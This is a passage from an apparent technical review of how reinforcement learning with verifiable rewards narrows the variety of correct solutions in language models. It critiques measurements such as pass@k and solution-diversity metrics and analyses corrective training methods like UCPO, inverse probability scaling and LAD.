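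*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the link by modelling training as an exponential reweighting of strategies that many problems share. The paper proves that when different strategies suit different problems, every update that raises pass@1 lowers success on some problem. For example, moving probability towards a strategy that solves nine out of ten problems lowers success on the tenth if that problem needs another strategy. Exponential reweighting by reward, like natural gradient, preserves the ratio between equally rewarded strategies. So pass@k can fall because problems share strategies, even when training gives no extra advantage to the likelier of two equally good strategies.

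### Diversity among correct solutions

A more direct approach is to count the different methods used in correct solutions. This count can mislead when the total number of samples is fixed, because a more accurate model produces more correct samples. In the exact vanilla example, the expected number of distinct correct outputs in eight samples rises from 1.40 at Z = 0.3 to 1.72 at Z = 0.9, even though A's lead over B grows.

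To avoid this problem, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, use the probability that two correct samples differ:

1 − Σ q_c²

The sum runs over the distinct correct solutions, and q_c is the share of solution c. In the vanilla example, the value falls from 0.44 to 0.28, as it should.

ModeBench is a benchmark in which a program checks each solution and identifies which one it is. The tasks include colouring a graph, planning under constraints, writing Python and solving algebra problems. In graph colouring, each valid colouring counts as a different solution. In algebra, the solutions reach the same answer by different steps.

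One study trained Qwen2.5-3B in five task domains, with five seeds each, using GRPO, its close variant Dr. GRPO, and a related method with a different objective, MaxRL. On test problems, the probability that two correct samples differ fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leaving out the five comparisons with MaxRL, it fell in at least 9 of 10. On the Python tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

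This is stronger evidence than pass@k because it measures q. It still doesn't show whether the solution that came to dominate was the most likely one at the start, since measured diversity falls whichever solution the model concentrates on. In graph colouring, any valid colouring earns full reward, which removes one complication. But the reasoning that leads to one colouring may fail more often than the reasoning that leads to another, and training would then favour the more reliable reasoning.

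Current commercial models also concentrate on few answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were valid, but the model produced only 1.16 distinct colourings per problem on average. We can't tell how much of this concentration came from reinforcement learning, because we have no measurements from before that stage.

Moussa and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base on 5,000 questions from BIRD, a dataset of questions to be answered with SQL database queries. They defined a strategy by the query's structure, such as joining two tables or filtering through a nested subquery. GRPO lowered pass@128 from 73.6% to 67.9%. The trained model's 128 samples per test question contained an average of 3.0 distinct correct strategies, and this count fell further behind the base model's as the number of samples grew. Pass@1 had roughly doubled, so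 a shortage of correct samples can't explain most of the difference.

Other runs confirm that methods with similar pass@k can differ in diversity. Two modified training methods reached 73.7% and 74.8% at k = 128, but averaged 6.2 and 9.1 correct strategies, respectively.

GRPO and the three comparison methods each retained between 34% and 39% of the correct strategies found in the base model's samples. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because a second set of 128 samples from the base model would also miss some rare strategies.

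They also tested questions with two valid readings. The base model's 128 samples covered both readings for 37.0% of these questions, compared with 4.2% after GRPO. This is a large practical loss, but the two readings may not have been equally rewarded. BIRD's test grades a query by comparing its results with those of one reference query. If the training reward worked the same way, the second reading would usually have received no reward.

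*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) grouped similar mathematical solutions and counted the groups. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of both incorrect and correct groups. The paper attributes base models' higher pass@k at large k to the loss of correct groups. This doesn't follow for any single problem, because a model can lose all but one kind of correct solution and still raise Z, the total probability of correct solutions.

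Mathematical methods are harder to identify than SQL structures or graph colourings. Text embeddings represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, but similarity between them may reflect wording as much as method. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) therefore used a language model to judge whether approaches differed. It analysed only problems with at least three distinct approaches, because many problems are too simple or too hard to have several. On 50 problems that people had also labelled, the judge's precision was 0.96 and its recall 0.87.

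*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) controls for accuracy by drawing exactly eight correct solutions per problem from each model it compares. It then removes the final answers and groups the remaining reasoning by embedding similarity. It repeats the draw 10,000 times and includes only the 441 MATH500 problems on which both models have enough correct solutions. It also compares solutions of matching length. Cheng and colleagues counted solution routes without fixing the number of correct solutions per problem.

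### Collapse during supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning often comes before reinforcement learning and can reduce diversity by itself. Dang and colleagues measured this in Gemma-2-2B, which they fine-tuned on worked mathematics solutions for ten passes through the data. At successive checkpoints, they sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem and measured:

- the fraction of distinct final answers;
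- the fraction of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations;
- the average similarity between the solutions' text embeddings.

Diversity fell on all three measures as fine-tuning continued, before any reinforcement learning. This was the main collapse in the study. The measures include incorrect solutions as well as correct ones. Since a GSM8K problem has only one correct final answer, a fall in the number of distinct answers shows that the model makes fewer kinds of error. Diversity in the sequences of operations reflects methods more directly, but it too would fall if errors disappeared.

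Their main measurement for reinforcement learning is pass@k. When they applied PPO to several fine-tuned checkpoints of Qwen2.5-0.5B, pass@1 kept improving while pass@k at larger k sometimes fell.

The ModeBench and SQL experiments measure the model immediately before reinforcement learning, which separates its effects from those of the earlier training stage. Moussa and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on a deliberately varied set of correct SQL queries, which brought pass@128 to 74.6%. Ordinary GRPO then removed variety that the fine-tuning had added. It lowered pass@128 to 68.5% and left an average of 3.0 correct strategies, the same number as GRPO without the fine-tuning.

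Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always reduce coverage. Yang fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for three passes over 1,405 problems with reference solutions. The fine-tuned model had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k up to 4,096, where it solved 24 more problems out of 3,000. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, fine-tuning also increased the number of distinct correct groups. Training length may explain part of the difference, because Dang and colleagues found that pass@k peaked early in fine-tuning and then declined.

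### Runs that widened coverage

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning, if continued for long enough, expands a model's reasoning boundary, meaning the set of problems it can solve with many attempts. According to Yang's summary, Liu and colleagues developed ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), used it to train a model on a wide range of domains, and contend that this expanded the model's boundary.

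In Yang's mathematics competition test, ProRL solved some problems that its base model had not, but failed three times as many that the base model had solved. On 542 programming problems, with an 8,000-token limit, ProRL improved pass@1 and had no confirmed loss at larger k. AceReason-Nemotron-7B outperformed its base model at every k up to 128 even on the mathematics problems, although its lead was statistically significant only up to k = 33.

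*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) separately tracks which problems become solvable and which become unsolvable during ordinary training. Some problems that the initial model failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but as training continued, a larger number became unsolvable, which hid the gains in the average. Some of these changes are probably chance, since a problem with a very low success rate may appear solvable in one set of samples but not another. But when the model trained only on problems that it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

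Wider coverage does not rule out rich-get-richer dynamics. A model can learn to solve new problems while concentrating probability on one method for each, as in the third row of the two-problem table.

### Other causes of lower diversity

Even among correct solutions, diversity can fall for reasons other than the vanilla growth law, such as a difference in success rates between methods. Suppose a model chooses equally often between two methods that succeed 60% and 50% of the time, and these rates stay fixed. Natural gradient, which gives no extra advantage to the more likely method, would make the better method about 7.4 times as common as the other after 20 units of time. The probability that two correct samples use different methods would fall from 0.50 to 0.18.

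Length can create such a difference. If one method needs longer solutions, more of them hit the token limit and earn no reward. In Yang's competition test, the base model behind DeepScaleR hit the limit in 7.8% of its answers, even with 32,000 tokens, compared with 0.7% for DeepScaleR. Training made overlong answers much rarer, so it may also have reduced the use of any method that tended to produce them. Comparing solutions of equal length after training wouldn't undo that selection.

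Another possible cause is general sharpening, in which a model gives more probability to outputs that were already likely. Suppose two correct outputs have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and an incorrect one has 0.3. Squaring all three and rescaling them to add up to 1 ignores the reward, but it raises Z, the total probability of the correct outputs, from 0.70 to 0.76 and increases the ratio between the two correct outputs from 2.5 to 6.25.

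Incorrect outputs could help separate these explanations. In the exact tabular model, vanilla policy gradient makes the probabilities of incorrect outputs more equal, whereas general sharpening makes them less equal. On problems that DeepScaleR and ProRL could no longer solve, one wrong answer was more dominant than on similarly hard problems that they still solved. This looks more like sharpening, but the comparison is between different problems after training, so it doesn't show how the wrong answers changed on each one. Shared parameters could also produce this pattern.

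Nguyen and colleagues found that, as training progressed, the model's samples became increasingly likely under the base model. Both explanations predict this. The base model's own samples, including the correct ones, also became less likely under the trained model, as we would expect if probability moved towards a few outputs.

Few of these studies record which correct solution became dominant. Moussa and colleagues examined three SQL questions in detail and found that the trained models sometimes settled on a strategy that the base model had rarely used. Neither the exact growth law nor general sharpening predicts this when strategies are equally successful, so chance, transfer from other questions or differences in success must have outweighed the base model's initial preference.

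## Altered updates as tests of the explanation

If the likelier correct output increases its share relative to the others because the update weights each output by its own probability, changing the weights should change the result. Several training methods change them. Some push equally rewarded outputs towards equal probability, while others aim to keep their existing proportions.

An equalising method can restore variety no matter what removed it, including luck, earlier fine-tuning or a difference in success rates, so its success is weak evidence about the cause. A ratio-preserving method is a better test because it removes the more likely output's extra advantage without favouring the less likely one. Any concentration that remains must therefore have another cause.

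### A penalty for uneven shares

Lochab and colleagues propose uniform-correct policy optimization, or UCPO. On each prompt it maximises:

ln Z − α KL(u‖q)

Here u is an even split over the m correct outputs, and α is the strength of the penalty, 0.2 by default. In the gradient, each correct output's ∇ln π has a weight of (1 − α)q(y) + α/m, so a rare output counts for more than its share of q. For a tabular softmax policy, the log-ratio of two correct outputs then changes at the rate:

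(q_i − q_j)(1 − α − Z)

The best policy under this objective splits probability evenly, but the path there is indirect. The likelier output keeps pulling ahead until Z reaches 1 − α, and only then do the shares start to even out. In the running example, A's lead over B grows from 2.0 to about 2.6 when Z is 0.8 and then shrinks. (This figure, like the other worked numbers below, is a new calculation.)

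The training algorithm works differently from the objective. It redistributes the total advantage that GRPO would give to a group's correct outputs, giving more to the less likely ones. Incorrect outputs keep their usual negative advantages, so the advantages still add up to zero, and the term that would have held back the common output cancels. With large groups, the log-ratio grows at 1 − α times its GRPO rate. When Z reaches 0.9, A is about 4.1 times as likely as B, compared with 5.0 under GRPO. The penalty has no effect in groups without errors because they have no advantage to redistribute.

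In a tabular simulation, Lochab and colleagues found that UCPO kept q close to uniform while Z stayed near 1. A mildly uneven start or a high α could explain this, because at α = 1 the redistributed update holds the ratio fixed. They don't give the α used in their comparison with GRPO.

A further complication with language models is that the formula uses the probabilities of complete solutions. Suppose a group contains four correct solutions and the least likely has a log-probability 10 below the others. Its inverse probability is about 22,000 times theirs, so it receives nearly all of the redistributed weight. With α at 0.2, the weights are about 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. In the running example, choosing elimination over substitution lowers a solution's log-probability by only 0.7, while length and wording can easily change it by 10. The extra weight therefore goes mostly to long or unusually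 worded solutions, whichever method they use.

### Results for the uniformity penalty

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition problems, with groups of eight and no KL penalty towards a reference policy. The table shows pass@1 and pass@64, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
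|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 |
| Entropy-based bonus | 40.1 / 75.5 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 32.1 / 72.4 |
| Pass@k reward | 35.1 / 77.9 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 28.8 / 71.1 |
| Prompt-level scaling | 39.1 / 77.4 | 46.7 / 81.2 | 31.8 / 71.6 |
| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

UCPO had the highest average pass@64 on all three models, but its lead over the next-best method was always less than one point. On the 1.5B model, the gain over GRPO is 17 more problems out of 1,318. The largest gain on a single benchmark, 13.3 points on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-7B, is four more problems out of 30. Lochab and colleagues don't report how much results vary between seeds.

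Two of the baselines serve as controls because, in the tabular model, neither changes the path that probability takes on a given prompt. Prompt-level scaling reduces the weight of easy prompts but multiplies all correct advantages on a prompt by the same factor, and a pass@k reward also treats a prompt's correct outputs alike. Prompt-level scaling still achieved between 41% and 74% of UCPO's gain in pass@64, which means that much of the gain doesn't require a change in how correct outputs share probability.

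The methods differ more clearly in diversity, measured as the fraction of formulas in a correct solution that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem. It averaged 0.182 for GRPO, 0.184 for prompt-level scaling, 0.187 for the pass@k reward and 0.215 for UCPO. A model with fewer correct solutions scores higher because it has fewer formulas to match, but this doesn't explain UCPO's lead over the two controls, which both had lower pass@1. The lead could still partly reflect new ways of writing the same step, because these count as new formulas and UCPO gives extra weight to unusual text.

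The main results for the 1.5B model probably overstate the gain somewhat, because Lochab and colleagues chose α = 0.2 for its pass@64 on the same benchmarks they used to report the results. Average pass@64 on four of the benchmarks was 81.9 for GRPO, 84.5 at α = 0.2 and 80.9 at α = 0.5. They attribute the fall at α = 0.5 to large, noisy weights.

### An entropy bonus leaves some errors

With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the optimal probabilities are proportional to exp(r/τ), as described earlier for exact policy gradient. Correct outputs are equally likely, but each incorrect output still has e^(−1/τ) times the probability of a correct one. Lochab and colleagues are therefore right that a small enough bonus would split probability evenly over correct outputs, but wrong that it would leave none on errors.

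The proof assumes that removing a small probability ε from incorrect outputs lowers entropy by an amount proportional to ε. But the decrease is closer to −ε ln ε, which outweighs the gain in reward once ε is small enough, so removing all probability from incorrect outputs is never optimal.

With one incorrect output and τ = 0.1, the optimal policy leaves a probability of only about 0.00002 on the error. But with a million incorrect outputs for every correct one, the optimal policy at the same τ is correct only about 2% of the time. In the paper's simulation, a larger entropy bonus left more probability on errors, which agrees with the corrected result. In language-model training, four entropy weights gave an average pass@64 between 80.3 and 82.0, compared with 81.9 for GRPO.

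### Dividing rewards by frequency

The inverse probability scaling proposed by Sinha and colleagues divides each output's reward by its probability and treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. With binary rewards and m correct outputs, a correct output's logit changes at the rate 1 − mπ_i, so the log-ratio changes at:

−m(π_i − π_j)

In the running example, this update is the same as maximum likelihood with both correct answers known in advance, and it leads to an even split of probability between them.

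The GRPO version estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. It scales the rewards before subtracting the group mean, whereas UCPO redistributes advantages afterwards, and this order changes the resulting advantages. If a group contains seven copies of A and one of B, the scaled rewards are 8/7 for each A and 8 for B, with a mean of 2, so each A has an advantage of −0.86 and B has an advantage of 6. Under UCPO, every advantage in this group would be zero.

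Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B Instruct on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose tasks have a known, finite set of valid answers. In its three tasks, the model proposes causal graphs that fit a set of interventions, block structures that match a view from above, and logical expressions that fit partial observations. Every valid answer earns a reward of 1. The table gives the percentage of valid answers that appeared in samples from the trained models, averaged over five seeds. FlowRL is another method designed to match the distribution of outputs to their rewards.

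| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Block structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Logical expressions | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These gains are far larger than those in pass@64, and they concern answers that really are equally rewarded. But coverage doesn't show how probability is divided among the answers. If one of eight answers had 65% of the probability and the others had 5% each, 100 samples would almost always include all eight. Coverage also rises with accuracy, which Sinha and colleagues don't report for these tasks. They also don't report the original model's coverage, so the results don't show whether GRPO lost answers or failed to gain them.

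Recovery also depends heavily on the settings. On causal graphs, inverse scaling with groups of four recovered 17.6% of the answers, slightly more than GRPO's 16.0%. The 43.9% in the table was the best result from 15 combinations of group size and a floor on the estimated probability. A higher floor weakens the correction for rare answers, yet in groups of eight, raising the floor from 0.1 to 0.2 increased recovery from 27.5% to 42.0%. If equalisation were the whole explanation, a weaker correction shouldn't do so much better. Sinha and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to a trade-off between bias and unstable updates.

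A small grid experiment in the same paper measures shares, though not in a language model. Two end points earn the same reward, but 35 routes lead to the first and only 7 to the second. GRPO with an entropy bonus ended up reaching the first nearly every time, while inverse scaling kept the two about equally common. With inverse scaling, the policy still used only a few routes to each end point. Because the scaling is based on counts of end points, it can protect variety only among the outcomes the researcher chose to count.

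The same limitation applies in mathematics. If an outcome means a final answer, all correct solutions to a problem count as one outcome and receive the same scaled reward. If it means the exact text, nearly every sample is unique and the scaling has almost no effect. To equalise probability across solution methods, the algorithm would need a way to identify which method each solution uses.

### Bonuses for unlikely solutions

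Other methods use a solution's probability to adjust its reward or advantage directly. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) studied formal theorem proving and concluded that GRPO mostly reinforces proofs the model is already likely to write and largely ignores rare correct ones. Their unlikeliness reward shifts reinforcement towards these rare correct proofs.

Gai and colleagues describe this reward as a penalty based on rank. Suppose that, in the running example, the penalty subtracts 0.25 from the reward of whichever correct output is more likely. The log-ratio of A to B then initially grows at 0.025 instead of 0.07. At probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, it shrinks at 0.015. If B overtook A, the penalty would move to B, so in the long run the two outputs would keep nearly equal probabilities.

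He and colleagues report large improvements in sample diversity and in the chance of finding a proof in many attempts. Their final model was competitive with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, an existing theorem prover. These results are evidence that extra reinforcement for rare proofs helps, but they don't isolate its effect on how probability is divided among proofs of the same theorem, because the success rate over many attempts can rise for other reasons.

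The differential smoothing method of Gai and colleagues subtracts γ_p ln π from the advantage of a correct output, which is a bonus because ln π is negative. For an incorrect output it adds γ_n ln π, which is a penalty. This is meant to spread probability over correct outputs while making errors less varied.

Their theory assumes that training reaches the exact optimum with a KL penalty of strength β. The correct part of the reward change then raises each correct output's starting probability to the power 1 − γ_p/β. A ratio of two to one becomes about 1.4 to one if γ_p is half of β, and even if they are equal. Above that, the originally rarer output becomes the more likely one. (Their theorem comparing this method with an ordinary entropy bonus has an inequality that, as printed, makes differential smoothing the less diverse of the two. This is probably a misprint, since they describe the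 opposite result.)

In ordinary gradient steps, the bonus's effect depends on the stage of training. B gets a larger bonus than A each time it is sampled, 2.30γ_p against 1.61γ_p, but A is sampled twice as often, so at the start of the running example the bonus makes A's lead grow slightly faster. Once errors have nearly disappeared, GRPO's own advantages fade and the bonus evens out the two outputs' probabilities.

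The bonus can also change the size of the updates. Gai and colleagues set γ_p to 0.03 on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. If a correct solution has a log-probability of −50, the formula adds 1.5 to its advantage. GRPO's advantage for a correct output is about 1.5 when the success rate is 30%, so the update for this solution would roughly double. Runs with and without the bonus at the same learning rate therefore differ in update size as well as in the relative weights of correct solutions.

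On Countdown, differential smoothing improved on GRPO by about 4% at every number of attempts. Across several models and mathematics benchmarks, it raised pass@1 by 0.2% to 2.9% and pass@64 by 0.5% to 6.7%. At 8,192 attempts, GRPO scored 3.8 points below the base model, while differential smoothing scored 1.6 points above it. The full method did better than versions that applied the change to only the correct or only the incorrect outputs. The gains in pass@1 suggest that the method does more than redistribute probability among correct solutions, since that alone would leave pass@1 unchanged.

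The benefit of extra variety seems to depend on the task. Gai and colleagues added an ordinary entropy bonus to GRPO on four tasks and measured pass@8. The bonus reduced pass@8 by 9.0% on logic puzzles, which had an average of 1.5 distinct correct solutions per problem, and increased it by 3.4% on Countdown, which had an average of 15.7. Splitting probability evenly among one problem's correct solutions can't raise pass@8 directly. More likely, exploration finds a correct solution more easily when there are many of them.

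### Methods that should preserve proportions

Learning advantage distributions, or LAD, comes closer to testing the growth law itself. Li and Li (2026), in *LAD*, train the policy to match a target proportional to:

π_old(y) exp(A(y)/h)

Here π_old is the policy that produced the samples, A(y) is the output's advantage and h is a temperature that controls the size of the change. The target multiplies the probabilities of outputs with equal advantages by the same factor, so it preserves their ratio, as in mirror descent.

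LAD preserves proportions only if training comes close to each target before collecting new samples. With binary rewards, the first gradient step after sampling gives all correct outputs one weight and all incorrect outputs another. For a tabular policy, this step points in the same direction as the vanilla gradient, so A pulls ahead of B. As with the projections in *RL's Razor*, A keeps this lead if the algorithm collects new samples before it has fitted the target.

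Li and Li tested LAD on a 50-armed bandit whose advantages formed three peaks. LAD recovered all three, while GRPO concentrated on one arm even though a KL penalty gave it the same theoretical optimum. The run updated π_old only twice in 4,000 steps, which left many steps to fit the policy to each target. It also started from a uniform policy, so it didn't test whether LAD preserves an uneven starting ratio.

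In the next experiment, which trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, LAD averaged 40.1% per attempt over six benchmarks, compared with 37.3% for both GRPO and FlowRL. Its pass@32 was 65.8%, 2.6 points above FlowRL's. On AIME problems, 35% of the three-word sequences in LAD's samples were distinct, compared with 23% for GRPO. A GPT-4 model scored the variety of reasoning at 2.58 for LAD and 2.04 for GRPO. But GRPO solved only about 9% of these problems per attempt, so most of the text in its samples came from wrong answers. LAD's writing and reasoning were more varied overall, but these figures don't measure how the model divided probability among correct solutions.

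*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related algorithm used to train the large commercial models Kimi K1.5 and K2. The algorithm samples outputs from the current policy π_t, then uses squared error to fit ln(π/π_t) to each output's advantage divided by h. It subtracts the average reward, whereas exact mirror descent would subtract the logarithm of a normalising sum that is hard to estimate from a few samples.

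The approximation changes the size of the update but not the ratio between equally rewarded outputs. Xu and colleagues solve for the policy that minimises the squared error and find that each probability changes by a factor:

exp(A(y)/h − W((λ/h²) exp(A(y)/h)))

W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w·e^w, and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor depends on the output only through its advantage. In the running example with h = 0.1, one complete update takes the policy from 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 to about 0.65, 0.32 and 0.03, so the first two probabilities are still in a ratio of two to one. The update is equivalent to mirror descent with an additional penalty on large changes in probability, and the penalty is stronger when the average reward is low.

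The first gradient step is again a multiple of the vanilla gradient, so the same condition applies as it did for LAD. Xu and colleagues report better performance than GRPO on mathematics, with greater stability and less training time. Those results don't show whether equally good solutions keep their proportions.

None of these language-model results gives the shares of known correct answers before and after training. HypoSpace comes closest, but it measures coverage rather than shares. Anschel and colleagues did measure shares when they rewarded groups for variety in choosing from lists, but they had no ordinary GRPO run for comparison. A direct test could use the cutoff-year experiment, in which two trained-in policies both answer correctly. It would compare ordinary GRPO with a method that closely fits each ratio-preserving target. If the growth law matters, the initially more common policy's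 share should increase more under GRPO than under the other method at the same overall success rate.

### Training on only successes or only failures

Another kind of experiment changes which samples the model learns from, without changing how correct solutions are weighted. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on mathematics. Positive-only training just reinforces correct responses, and negative-only training just penalises incorrect ones.

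Negative-only training improved on the base model at every number of attempts, k, up to 256, and often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. Positive-only training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger k. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to reduced diversity.

The exact growth law predicts no difference between positive-only training, which gives rewards of 1 and 0, and negative-only training, which gives 0 and −1. The two sets of rewards differ by a constant, which does not change the expected gradient. In the running example, the log-ratio of A to B grows at 0.07 under both. With exact single-step updates and the same step size, the two policies would stay identical throughout training, so the observed difference must come from sampling, normalisation, repeated steps on the same batch or the optimizer.

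Sampling alone makes a large difference. The table shows how the log-ratio changes when each update uses one sampled output, with a step size of 1 and no baseline.

| Output sampled | Chance | Change under positive-only training | Change under negative-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Average | | +0.07 | +0.07 |

The averages agree, but the variance is more than 100 times larger under positive-only training. If A and B start with equal probability, positive-only training makes their probabilities unequal as soon as it samples either one. Negative-only training keeps them exactly equal, because a penalty on C raises both logits by the same amount. Once the policy stops making errors, negative-only updates stop, but positive-only updates keep moving probability between A and B.

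So chance should concentrate probability faster under positive-only training, which fits the direction of the results. But under negative-only training, the average drift still works against a rarer correct output. If A starts ahead, each penalised error raises A's logit more than B's, and with small steps A is still about five times as likely as B when Z reaches 0.9.

Repeated steps on the same batch could widen the gap between the methods. If the batch contains A and C but not B, positive-only steps keep raising A at B's expense, while negative-only steps initially take probability from C and raise both A and B. The optimizer can also matter, because AdamW generally rescales the noisy positive-only gradients differently from the steadier negative-only ones. The two runs may therefore take steps of different sizes even at the same learning rate.

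The result is good evidence that details missing from the expected gradient affect a model's performance over many attempts. It is much weaker evidence about q, because pass@k on a problem depends only on Z.
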